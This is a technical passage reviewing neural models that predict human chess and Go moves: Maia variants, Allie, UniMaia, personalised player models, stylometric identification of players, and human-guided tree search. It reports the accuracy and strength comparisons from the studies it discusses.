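The test positions come from blitz games played in 2022. According to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, the test excludes moves made with under 30 seconds left and the first five moves of each game, though Monroe and colleagues say the first ten. Allie's developers sampled the games so that each 100-point rating band contributed roughly equally. Strong players therefore make up a much larger share of the test than they would of a random sample of Lichess games, and 57.1 per cent is not the accuracy to expect on a typical player.

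The smaller Maia-3 models allow a rough breakdown of Maia-3's 5.1-point lead over Maia-2. A 5-million-parameter version that receives only the current position, as Maia-2 does, scores 54.0 per cent, which is 2.0 points above Maia-2 with less than a quarter of the parameters. This gain comes from some mixture of better design, different training games and a finer treatment of ratings above 2000. Adding the seven earlier positions brings another 1.4 points, and enlarging the network to 79 million parameters brings the last 1.7.

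The scores for two of the older models may be slightly too low. The comparison lists Maia as receiving no earlier positions, although the original networks take in the previous 12 plies. If the test withheld them, Maia's score is probably a point or more too low. GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, had to predict club players' moves from text with a heading that named the players as world champions Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2900 and 2800.

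Allie's developers found that doubling the size of their model added only 0.3 points, while halving its training data lowered the score by 1.0. They concluded that Allie mainly lacked data, and that large gains would be hard without more. As the table shows, Maia-3 later scored 1.4 points higher than Allie with less than a quarter of the parameters. It used newer games and a different design, so Allie's plateau reflected its own set-up rather than a limit on how predictable people are.

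### What earlier positions add

The original Maia did better when given the earlier moves of a game, but the developers of Maia-2 left them out. They accepted that history might influence people but described the effect as "anecdotally small". Using only the current position also made training more efficient and let the model handle puzzles, which have no history.

Monroe and colleagues later measured the effect with three versions of the 5-million-parameter model.

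| Earlier positions in the input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% |
| 7 | 55.4% |
| 31 | 55.4% |

The gain of 1.4 points is more than three times Maia-2's lead over Maia on the same test. It is largest for low-rated players and shrinks steadily as ratings rise. A little of it may come from castling rights, which Maia-3's input does not state directly. Most of it probably comes from human habits. People carry on with plans, respond to the piece that has just moved and recapture almost automatically, but the current position alone does not show which piece moved last.

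In a model this small, providing 31 earlier positions helps no more than providing seven. Monroe and colleagues suggest that history helps because it reveals something about the player, but if that were the main reason, the longer history should help more, because it contains more of the player's decisions. The result fits better with the idea that people respond to the last few moves, although a larger network might make use of a longer record.

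In CSSLab's public release, the model uses only the current position unless the user turns on the history option. Monroe and colleagues hid some of the history in 5 per cent of training examples so that the model could work without it, but their comparison suggests that it is still less accurate that way.

### Describing the player in words

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) replaces the numerical rating with a written description. It builds on a strong Leela network, which stays unchanged. A language model with 3 billion parameters, already trained on chess text, processes a description such as "a cautious club player is playing White". A second network, connected to Leela's layers, uses the language model's output to adjust Leela's calculations at every step. These adjustments start at zero, so UniMaia begins training as an ordinary strong engine and gradually learns to depart from its best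 play.

UniMaia was trained on about 67 million positions, compared with 9.15 billion for Maia-2. On a test drawn from the same source as Allie's, UniMaia matched 55.5 per cent of human moves, compared with 56.4 per cent for Allie, 52.3 per cent for the blitz version of Maia-2 and 41.3 per cent for the unmodified Leela network. If the models sampled their moves instead of playing the most probable one, UniMaia would match 42.2 per cent and Allie 44.1 per cent.

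UniMaia beat Allie by 2 points on a test that used varied written descriptions, but some of those descriptions named the opening or listed its moves, which Allie did not receive.

UniMaia's predictions change fairly smoothly as the rating in the description rises, even though the rating is given only as text. At very low ratings, however, it starts to play better again. The training games contained no players rated below 600, and Siu and Istead think that without such examples UniMaia plays more like the strong Leela network it is built on. The same could happen in any imitator built on an expert system when it has few records of the people it has to imitate.

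On the model's download page, *UniMaia* (2026), Siu and Istead warn that descriptions with similar meanings can produce different moves and that the model may not play at the requested strength or in the requested style. Its ability to match a style is especially doubtful because they generated the training descriptions from game records, which contain ratings, titles, openings and time limits but no labels for playing style, such as "cautious".

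### Does play at lower ratings have a ceiling near 50 per cent?

Maia-3's advantage is very uneven across ratings. Among very strong players, it beats earlier models that do not search by up to 5 points. At low and middle ratings the gains are small, and Monroe and colleagues write that accuracy there "appears to saturate at around 50%". In their view, weaker players have simple ideas but apply them inconsistently, so most of the remaining errors are ones that no model could avoid. Strong players are more consistent but harder to model, which leaves more to gain. (Maia-3's accuracy falls again above 2600, for reasons that may be different.)

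Their best evidence is that increasing the network's size improves predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. If a larger network barely improves predictions for weak players, the smaller one has probably found most of the patterns in its input. But this applies only to the input the networks share. Maia-3 receives neither the clock reading nor the player's identity, so variation caused by either would appear random regardless of the network's size.

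Without earlier positions as input, accuracy at low ratings would have levelled off at a lower figure, and the difference could have been blamed on inconsistent players. But part of that apparent inconsistency was predictable from the previous few moves, and including them improved accuracy most for the players who seemed most random.

*Predicting Human Chess Moves* trained seven n-gram models, one for each range of ratings. An n-gram model predicts the next item in a sequence from the few before it, and these used the previous four moves without any representation of the board. To estimate a player's level, the system picked the model that gave the game's moves the highest probability. It chose the right rating group 31.7 per cent of the time from the first 16 plies, compared with 14.3 per cent for random guessing, but only 26.8 per cent of the time from 100 plies. Predicting moves with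 the chosen model improved first-guess accuracy by up to 6.6 per cent over a benchmark that took the most confident prediction from all seven.

Beginners and experts accounted for much of the dip in accuracy around the 50th ply, which *Predicting Human Chess Moves* attributes to the players rather than the models. Results from networks that receive the position or the full list of moves suggest otherwise. Allie's developers found that every model they tested became more accurate as the game went on, and Siu and Istead found that UniMaia's accuracy generally rises with both players' ratings. Experts are therefore quite predictable in the middle game, but four moves of history without a board are not enough to predict moves after the opening.

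The most direct way to test whether a missing input matters is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the input and one without, and compare their NLL at each rating. Nobody has published this comparison for the clock with a model as accurate as Maia-3. Siu and Istead come closest with UniMaia-Aux, a version further trained on descriptions that include the time limit, the time left and the time spent on previous moves. Adding these details raised its accuracy on Lichess games from 54.8 to 55.5 per cent, but accuracy fell from 60.9 to 58.7 per cent on a collection of mostly in-person tournament games.

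The clock may still matter despite the fall. Clock times are often missing from records of games played in person, and UniMaia is sensitive to wording, so the longer description may itself have contributed to the fall. The results are also not broken down by rating, so they cannot test the claim about weaker players. Maia-3's training and test data exclude moves made with under 30 seconds left, so the worst time scrambles cannot explain its plateau. But it still treats a player with 40 seconds left the same as one with three minutes.

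Positions that occur many times would allow a test that does not depend on any model. Suppose people choose among the moves in a position with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Two people choosing independently agree with probability Σp², and this rate limits the highest accuracy that any model can reach:

Σp² ≤ largest p ≤ √(Σp²)

Both limits still hold for averages over many positions. If players with similar ratings agreed 40 per cent of the time, the highest accuracy possible for a model that knows only the position and the ratings would be between 40 and 63 per cent. If players who also had similar amounts of time left agreed more often, some of the apparent randomness would come from differences in remaining time.

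The same calculation works for an individual player. If someone who meets a position twice repeats the same move 65 per cent of the time, the ceiling on the accuracy of a model of that person lies between 65 and 81 per cent. This estimate would probably be too high for the whole game, because the positions people meet repeatedly are mostly openings, which they play from memory. Still, if players repeat their own moves much more often than they match others of the same rating, much of what looks like inconsistency in Maia-3's results would be differences between individuals.

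## Predicting one player rather than the average

A model that receives only a player's rating predicts what players of that rating do as a group, which may not match how any one of them plays. Suppose 60 per cent of the players at some rating always open with the king's pawn and the other 40 per cent always open with the queen's pawn. An accurate model gives the two moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it samples its moves, it switches between the two openings from game to game, which nobody in the group does.

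NLL puts a number on this loss. Even a perfect population model has a higher average NLL than perfect models of the individual players would have, and the difference is

average KL(player || population) = entropy of the group's moves − average entropy of each player's own moves

In the example, each player is entirely predictable, so the difference equals the full entropy of the group's choice, 0.67 nats. This difference is the mutual information between player and move. It measures both how much knowing the player helps to predict the move and how much knowing the move helps to identify the player. Researchers have studied both problems in chess.

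### Fine-tuning Maia on one person's games

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020, final version 2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 400 Lichess players, who had average ratings between 1000 and 2000 and had each played at least 20,000 games. They expected these personal networks to do little better than networks trained on many players' games. They started each network as a copy of the Maia model for players rated 1900, then trained it further on 80 per cent of one player's blitz games, with every layer free to change. Starting from a Maia model closer to the player's own rating made little difference.

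In games kept out of training, excluding the first ten plies, the personal networks matched 4 to 5 percentage points more moves than the original Maia that best predicted each player. These population models missed about 48 per cent of the players' moves, so personal training reduced the misses by roughly a tenth.

The gain depends heavily on how much a person has played.

| Games played | Nearest Maia | Personal network | Difference (points) |
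|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Each row covers different people, grouped by the minimum number of games they had played. For players with about 1,000 games, using a personal network gave worse predictions than not using one. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting, which means that the network learned chance patterns in a small sample as if they were the player's habits.

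Memorised openings cannot explain the gain, because the personal networks stayed more accurate throughout the game, and by the 30th ply almost none of the test positions had appeared in the player's training games. The networks also predicted moves of every quality better, from the best moves to serious blunders. They did slightly better on games from December 2020, played after all the training games, than on the ordinary test set, so the habits they had learned did not fade quickly. Early attempts with grandmasters brought smaller gains.

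People also differ in how predictable they are. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) built one network for 47,864 chess players. It stores 256 numbers for each player, which control how it combines a shared set of small adjustments. Its accuracy ranged from 45 to 69 per cent depending on the player, so the average accuracy for a rating band is a poor guide to how predictable any one player in it is.

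### Identifying players from their games

Behavioural stylometry identifies people from their decisions, as traditional stylometry identifies authors from their writing style. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, first presented in 2021, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the games of 16,181 Lichess players. The network turns each of a player's moves into a list of numbers, then combines the moves of a game into a single list of 512 numbers. Training uses a method borrowed from speaker recognition to make the lists from one person's games more alike and those from different people's games less alike. The average of a player's lists over many games then represents that player.

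The system identifies a player by averaging 100 unlabelled games and looking for the closest match among the candidates, each represented by 100 known games. The researchers compared it with a simple baseline that uses only five consecutive moves from each game.

| Candidates | Part of the game | Correctly identified | Five-move baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,844 Lichess players | All moves | 98% | 93% |
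| 2,844 Lichess players | From move 15 | 86% | 24% |
| 41,184 Lichess players | From move 15 | 54% | 8% |
| 2,157 high-ranked players | From move 15 | 31% | 4% |

The figures for 2,844 candidates come from 578 players whose games the network had never trained on. Guessing at random would succeed about once in 2,844 attempts. The system can identify 93 per cent of players from the first five moves alone, because people repeat their favourite openings. Differences in strength do not explain how it identifies players later in the game. When all the candidates came from a single 100-point rating band, the system was right at least 92 per cent of the time, although these groups were smaller, with at most 522 members.

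The opening still has an influence after the first moves are dropped, because the pawns on the board at move 15 show how the game began. When the researchers split one player's games as White by first move, the two sets differed about as much as the games of two separate players. A network trained only on moves from the 15th onwards identified 39 per cent of 232 players, against 99 per cent for the main network. Some of the 86 per cent therefore probably reflects the kinds of position people steer towards, rather than how they play them.

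The personal Maia networks are a more direct test because they predict a player's choice in a given position. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 on 100 games by one player and picked the network that matched the most moves. This identified the right player 95 per cent of the time when they left out the first ten plies, and 55 per cent when they left out the first 30. When they used whole games but counted only blunders, the method was right 98.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with all moves. So a player's mistakes are at least as distinctive as the rest of their play, and a model given only the player's rating averages these differences away.

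Small differences between players can be enough to identify them almost perfectly. Singling out one person among 2,844 takes about 8 nats (the natural logarithm of 2,844), which is only 0.002 nats per move when spread over 100 games of 40 moves each. Stylometry therefore shows that players have stable habits, but those habits could be too slight to improve the prediction of any single move by much.

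### Personal models from 20 games

Fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take a typical person around 1,000 hours. Tang, Jiao and colleagues designed Maia4All for players who have played fewer. Their paper, *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

Maia4All builds on Maia-2 but replaces its list of 128 numbers for each rating band with a list for each person. The developers first chose the 100 most active players in each of 11 rating bands as prototypes. They retrained the network on these 1,100 players, with a separate list for each. For a new player, a second network compares the player's moves with those of the prototypes and averages the lists of the most similar ones. Training then starts from that average and adjusts only the new player's 128 numbers.

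The test used 110 players who were not among the prototypes.

| Model | With about 20 games | With about 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2, not personalised | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Maia-2, personalised directly | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Maia4All, starting from the player's rating | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| Maia4All, starting from similar prototypes | 53.2% | 53.7% |

Maia4All gains about 1.8 points with 20 games per player, as much as the earlier method gained with 5,000. On this basis, Tang and colleagues call their approach 250 times more data-efficient. However, the two gains come from different players and different base models, and Maia4All also needs the long records of its 1,100 prototypes. Some of its gain may reflect strength rather than style, because a personal list can separate a 2100 player from a 2500 player, whom Maia-2 puts in the same band.

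Going from 20 games to 500 adds less than half a percentage point. Letting the whole network change as well gives slightly better results with 500 games (54.0 per cent) but slightly worse ones with 20, presumably because of overfitting again.

### What a player's identity adds to Maia-3

Carlson measured how much knowing the player's identity improves the predictions of a stronger model. MATILDA, the program in *Matilda*, starts from Maia-3's predictions and adjusts them, partly with the help of a chess engine. For this experiment, Carlson froze the whole model and trained only a list of 32 numbers for each player and a small shared layer that feeds the list into the model. Carlson compared the result with the same model using a generic list, learned from training examples with the player's identity hidden.

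For players rated 2500 and above, the personal list reduced NLL by 0.41 per cent, from 1.070 to 1.066 nats, while top-1 accuracy stayed at 62.8 per cent. The lists seem to shift probability between reasonable moves without often changing which one ranks first. Among 3,922 weaker players, the improvement rose steadily as ratings fell, from 0.28 per cent at 2250–2500 to 1.39 per cent at 1000–1250. Carlson suggests that weaker players find a wider range of moves reasonable. The result means that some of the apparent randomness of weak players, which limits Maia-3's accuracy, comes from differences between individuals.

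At ratings of 2500 and above, the gain is concentrated in the opening, where it reaches 1.35 per cent over the first ten plies. Predictions improve more for castling and quiet pawn moves than for checks. Much of the opening gain could come from repertoire, since about a third of the test decisions in the first ten plies repeated a position and move from the same player's training data. The personal list improved NLL by 0.6 per cent when players had more than a minute left, but worsened it by 0.3 per cent when they had less than ten seconds. Time pressure may hide players' habits, either by leading them all to the same obvious moves or by making their choices more random.

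A new player's list starts to improve predictions after about 60 moves, or roughly two games. Fitting it to only ten moves made predictions 0.79 per cent worse, while fitting it to 500 improved them by 0.94 per cent. The same method produced no measurable gain in Go, although the professionals in that test had only three training games each.

These improvements can't be compared directly with the much larger 4 to 5 points from fine-tuning. Carlson reports percentages of total NLL, including the part that no model can remove, while the fine-tuning study reports percentage points of accuracy. On Carlson's scale, Maia4All's gain from 20 games would be about 3.5 per cent. The base models also differ. Maia-3 is the most accurate of them, so a personal list has less to add. Carlson's comparison with a generic list is also stricter, because it excludes any benefit from extra training in general.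 Carlson's method learns 32 numbers per player and Maia4All learns 128, while fine-tuning can change every parameter in a network. None of these papers tests the three methods on the same players and positions, so their results cannot show which method imitates an individual player best.

### A typical player and a particular one

Training a program to imitate particular players can make it worse at imitating typical ones. The personal Maia networks predicted other people's moves less accurately than the ordinary Maias did. Similarly, after Maia4All's network had trained on the prototypes, its accuracy when given only a new player's rating was 50.1 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for the original Maia-2.

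At best, Maia-2 and Maia-3 imitate the typical player at a rating level, giving each move the probability that a randomly chosen player at that level would play it. Even then, a whole game by such a model need not resemble one person's game. If the model samples each move separately, it may play like an aggressive player on one turn and a cautious player on the next. Always playing the most probable move avoids this but averages out individual players' mistakes.

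Fine-tuned networks, Maia4All and MATILDA's player lists are meant to imitate a particular player, and most of the evidence for them comes from single moves in positions from that player's own games. The stylometry network can tell players apart but cannot imitate them, because it does not generate moves.

Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tested whether personal models also reproduce whole games between two people. Hanna trained a model of each of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against opponents outside this group. The models then played 10,000 games for each of the 28 pairings, and Hanna compared these games with 1,609 real ones between the same players.

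One version replaced the rating input with a learned list of numbers for each player, which mainly brought the shares of wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones. Another version adjusted the probabilities of the five most likely moves for each player, and it mainly made the openings more like those the players chose. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight learned identities to the eight players, the correct one matched the real openings best. The second version had therefore learned something specific to each person that carried over to new opponents, though it barely brought the results closer to the real ones.

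A combination of the two methods improved both measures, but Hanna devised it after seeing the first results. The simulated players could not resign or agree to a draw, as grandmasters often do. All the models also used Stockfish to make poor moves less likely. There is therefore evidence that the personal models imitate some of a particular player's choices and opening habits, but not yet that they imitate the way that person plays a whole game.

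## Adding search to human chess and Go models

None of the Maia models looks ahead before it moves, and the strongest of the original nine plays well below the level of the people it imitates. Search would add the missing calculation, but engines search for the best move, so adding it could easily make an imitator less human. The effect depends on how closely the search follows the imitation policy. With suitable settings, a short search makes an imitator slightly better at predicting human moves and much stronger as a player.

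### How the imitation policy guides the search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of possible continuations, one playout at a time. Each playout starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the tree does not yet contain. The network estimates the value of that position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and the search updates the average value of every move along the path. At each step on the way down, it follows the move with the highest score:

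score(a) = Q(a) + c_puct × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the playouts through move a, and P(a) is the probability the imitation policy gives that move. N is the number of playouts through the position, and n(a) is the number that chose a. The search therefore favors moves that have led to good results, that people often play, or that it has rarely tried. When the search ends, the program's new policy gives each move a probability equal to its share of the playouts.

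Engineers devised this rule by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. The new policy π comes close to maximising

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P || π), where λ = c_puct × √N / (K + N)

and K is the number of legal moves. The first term is the expected value of the program's move, and the second is a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. Given the current value estimates, each playout goes to the move whose extra visit would raise this total fastest, so the visit shares climb towards the maximum. As N grows, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. A longer search therefore follows the imitation policy less closely unless c_puct rises too.

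The approximation is loose for short searches. Assuming a fixed target, Grill and colleagues prove that the error in any move's probability is at most (K − 1) / (K + N), which is 0.36 for 30 legal moves and 50 playouts. They also give the exact solution:

π(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier example, the network gives a natural-looking mistake a probability of 0.6 and the sound move 0.3. Here a third move has the remaining 0.1, and looking ahead shows that the sound move is worth 0.3 and the other two are worth 0. Jacob and colleagues leave K out of the formula and do not count the first playout, which only evaluates the starting position, so λ is c_puct divided by 7 for 50 playouts. The exact solution then gives these probabilities.

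| c_puct | λ | Natural-looking mistake | Sound move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.43 | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 24% | 72% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 13% | 85% | 2% |

At very high values of c_puct, the search reproduces the imitation policy. As c_puct approaches zero, the program picks the move with the highest estimated value, however rarely people play it. Neither extreme predicts people well in every position. A c_puct between 0.5 and 1 fits strong players well when 80 per cent of them find the sound move, but it predicts lower-rated players badly when most of them make the mistake.

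The penalty here is KL(P || π), the reverse of the one in the safety proposals and in piKL-Hedge, a related search method for Diplomacy. The direction matters for moves that people almost never play. Suppose the imitation policy gives such a move a probability of 0.001, and the move is worth 0.3 while every other move is worth 0. With λ at 0.14, the exact solution gives the move a probability of 52 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent if the penalty is reversed. In practice, a search with a c_puct of 1 would need about 1,000 playouts before it first tried the move, so a search of 50 playouts stays close to human play partly because it is short. Jacob and colleagues did not find the direction critical in their experiments.

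### Fifty playouts in chess and Go

Jacob and colleagues added a search of 50 playouts to three of the original Maia models and to a Go model. The policies and value estimates came from human games, so no stronger engine guided the search. The Go model was trained on professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested on about 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016. The chess test left out openings and time scrambles, as the original Maia test did. The table shows how often each program's first choice matched the human move.

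| Model | No search | c_puct 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

Search improved every model at its best setting, but the gain for Maia 1100 is only 0.2 points. The standard errors are about 0.1, and picking the best of five settings slightly inflates the gain, so search may not help at that level. Maia 1900's gain of 1.1 points is clearly real. Its best c_puct is also lower, so the search can depart further from the imitation policy before accuracy suffers. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan more deeply and respond to smaller differences in value.

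Search also improved the probabilities assigned to human moves. At the best settings, NLL fell from 1.476 to 1.465 nats for Maia 1500, from 1.440 to 1.418 for Maia 1900 and from 1.388 to 1.359 for the Go model. Jacob and colleagues did not report it for Maia 1100. They calculated NLL from the exact solution instead of the visit shares, because a short search often gives no playouts to the move a person chose, which would make an NLL based on visit shares infinite.

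If search helps because people calculate, it should help more when people have more time. The chess results mostly follow this pattern.

| Time per player | Gain for Maia 1500 (points) | Gain for Maia 1900 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 minutes | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 minutes | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 15 minutes, plus 15 seconds a move | 0.7 | 2.2 |

There were far fewer slow games, so the figures in the last row have standard errors of around half a point. The general trend is more reliable than any single figure. Each Maia's gain was also larger when it predicted players rated above its own training band. The way people's moves change as they improve therefore partly resembles the effect of adding a little look-ahead to a weaker player's policy.

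Search without a human policy to guide it does not make a program play like a human. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, a leading Go program trained by self-play, and found that they matched only 35 to 43 per cent of the professionals' moves.

### A small change in accuracy and a large change in strength

To measure strength, Jacob and colleagues played the model with search against the same model without it, for 1,000 games at each setting. The table gives the score of the version with search, counting a draw as half a win. Both versions sampled their moves at a temperature of 1 in one set of games and 0.3 in the other.

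| c_puct | Maia 1900, temperature 1 | Maia 1900, temperature 0.3 | Go, temperature 1 | Go, temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.2% | 62.4% | 73.2% | 63.3% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 72.3% | 80.5% | 74.1% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 86.1% | 87.6% | 85.3% |
| 1 | 92.2% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| 0.5 | 94.4% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 97.0% |

The setting that predicts 1900-rated players best, a c_puct of 2, improves accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and scores 86 to 88 per cent against the plain model. By the Elo formula, that score is a lead of about 320 to 350 points. At a c_puct of 1, the program scores over 92 per cent and still predicts players better than the plain model does. Accuracy falls below the plain model's only at a c_puct of 0.5, and then by just 0.8 percentage points. A program can therefore become far stronger than the players it imitates with little change in its accuracy.

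A search that prevents a single losing blunder in 40 moves can save the game but changes only 2.5 per cent of the program's moves. Its accuracy in matching human moves therefore changes by at most 2.5 percentage points, and by less if people sometimes make the same blunder.

These results seem to contradict the 2020 test in which search lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 points. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used only ten playouts per move in that test, but this alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since fewer playouts mean a larger λ, which pulls the search more strongly towards the imitation policy. Jacob and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the search parameters of a standard engine. In their own results, search with a c_puct of 0.5 similarly lowered Maia 1100's accuracy by 3.7 points.

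The value a search assumes for moves it has not yet tried is another setting that may have contributed. Some programs count an untried move as a loss, while Jacob and colleagues use the average value of the moves already tried. After ten playouts most legal moves remain untried, so the assumption could matter a great deal. Neither team changed one setting at a time, so the exact cause is uncertain. Maia's developers have since acknowledged in *Maia-2* that search can improve prediction.

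The win rates come from games between two versions of one model, so a 350-point lead over the weaker version may not carry over to human opponents. Jacob and colleagues did not test their programs against people.

### Allie's model of the whole game

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports the first large test of such a search against people, using a chess program called Allie. Allie processes a game much as a language model processes text. Its input is a sequence containing the two players' ratings, the time limit and then every move so far. The network never receives the board, so it has to reconstruct the position from the moves. Training started from the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and used 91 million blitz games from 2022.

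Allie learned the rules of chess almost perfectly from these games. Its first choice was legal in practically every position from human games and in 99.9 per cent of positions from games made of random legal moves. This fell to 96.6 per cent in random positions where the king was in check, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports that Allie gave illegal moves 4.1 per cent of the probability there, compared with 0.2 per cent in human games. So the model is less reliable in positions unlike its training data, although positions this strange rarely arise in real play.

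After each move, Allie predicts the next move, how many seconds a person would spend on it, and who will win. It predicts the winner about as well as Stockfish does after examining a million positions. Allie occasionally does better, perhaps because it also receives the players' ratings.

Allie's predicted thinking times have a correlation of 0.70 with human times, so they account for about half of the variation. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports that the predictions tend to be too short and suggests that the model hedges because people play most blitz moves in under five seconds. Training encourages this by penalising the squared error, which makes the average time people would take in a position the best prediction, even if a few would think for half a minute. A program that waits for exactly the predicted time therefore varies its pace less than a person does. If Allie's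 predictions are accurate averages, their standard deviation is about 70 per cent of that of human thinking times. Allie also receives the time limit but not the time remaining, so it cannot adjust its pace to the clock.

Allie's vocabulary includes resignation as a move. Allie resigns when it gives this a higher probability than any legal move and its value estimate is below −0.9. It resigned in 86.4 per cent of the positions where a person did, and in 0.1 per cent of those where a person played on. The second rate applies to every move, and Allie's training games average roughly 35 moves by each player, so it would amount to about one early resignation in 30 games, or fewer if some games contain several such positions.

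### Searching longer where people think longer

Allie uses the same kind of MCTS, but the number of playouts is proportional to the predicted human thinking time, with an average of 50. It therefore looks further ahead in difficult positions. A longer search would normally weaken the imitation policy's influence, so Allie raises c_puct with the square root of the number of playouts to keep λ, and thus that influence, roughly constant.

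The developers tested Allie on Lichess in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people rated about 1000 to 2600. Their opponents were four versions of Allie and the original Maia models. Three versions of Allie received the opponent's rating and were meant to play at that level. The fourth had its own rating set to 2500 and always played its most probable move, to test how strong the policy could be without search.

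*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* groups opponents into 200-point rating bands and estimates each program's strength from its score against each band. The gap is the absolute difference between the program's estimated strength and its opponents' average rating.

| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
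| Maia (nearest rating) | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top move at 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 playouts every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, playouts vary | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie was a fair match for most players rated below 2100 but scored only 11 per cent against those above 2400. Always playing the most probable move made it about 700 rating points too strong for the weakest group and still left it 240 points too weak for the strongest. With the variable search, Allie played at about 2528 against the strongest group.

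Both versions of Allie with search match human moves 55.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.7 per cent for Allie without search. This small gain comes from matching the moves of players rated 2300 and above. Against 2500-rated players, however, the two versions with search differ in strength by 210 points, and the stronger one is nearly 400 points above the version without search. Move-matching accuracy therefore barely reflects the effect of search on playing strength.

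Against low-rated players, search made Allie's strength a slightly worse match. Allie played at 1134 against 1100-rated players without search and at 1196 with the variable search, whose largest gap is at about this rating. A likely reason is that weaker players' moves are best matched by a search that stays closer to the imitation policy, as Jacob and colleagues found in their experiments. A larger λ at low ratings might remove most of the excess strength.

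The average gaps are less precise than they look. If the games were spread evenly, each program played about 190 against each group of opponents, which gives its estimated strength a standard error of around 25 points. Even a perfectly matched program would then show an average gap of about 20 points. The difference between 49 and 80 is therefore less certain than the difference at 2500, although the certainty there also depends on how many games were played against such strong players. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* describes Allie's play at that level as grandmaster strength. But the grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500 on the international federation's scale, and Lichess ratings are not directly comparable.

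The developers interpret the variable search's advantage as evidence that human-like reasoning at critical moments helps a program play at expert level. The comparison with a fixed 50 playouts shows that it helps to use more playouts on some positions than on others, but not that human thinking time is the best way to choose those positions. Testing that would require another version that assigns extra playouts based on a different sign of difficulty, such as how close the policy's ratings of its top moves are.

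### Can people tell the program from a person?

A program can match a player's strength without seeming human. In a survey after games on Lichess, 28.9 per cent of respondents strongly agreed that Allie played like a human, compared with 24.8 per cent for Maia. The gap was wider for enjoyment, at 38.6 against 27.5 per cent. All the respondents knew they were playing a program, which probably affected their answers.

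*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reprints some of the players' comments, which point to differences that accuracy does not measure. Players complained of blunders late in the game and long pauses before obvious moves. One player rated 2038, who faced the version without search, saw no reason for the way it gave away a piece. Another, rated 2004, noticed that the version with variable search was too willing to exchange pieces when it was already a piece down, which makes a comeback harder. One player thought Allie resigned exactly when a person would, while another could not get it to resign at all.

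The complaints about late blunders and the finding that Allie predicts moves best near the end of a game can both be true. Many late moves are nearly forced and so easy to predict, which raises average accuracy, but a single bad move at that stage is often decisive and easy to remember.

In *Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024), 24 players each played eight five-minute games, two against each of four opponents, and had to say whether the opponent was a person or an engine. The games began from balanced positions after nine moves, so memorised openings offered few clues. The opponents always took about ten seconds to move, so players could not judge them by their speed.

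| Opponent | Games in which players thought it was human (out of 48) |
|---|---|
| Human rated about 1136 | 34 |
| Maia 1100, no search | 33 |
| Stockfish, weakened to level 4 of 20 | 18 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 12 |

Players thought they were facing a human almost exactly as often against Maia as against a real human. But the test had only 48 games for each opponent, so it could easily have missed a true difference of 10 or 15 percentage points. Players used words such as "strange" and "weird" most often during games against the weakened Stockfish.

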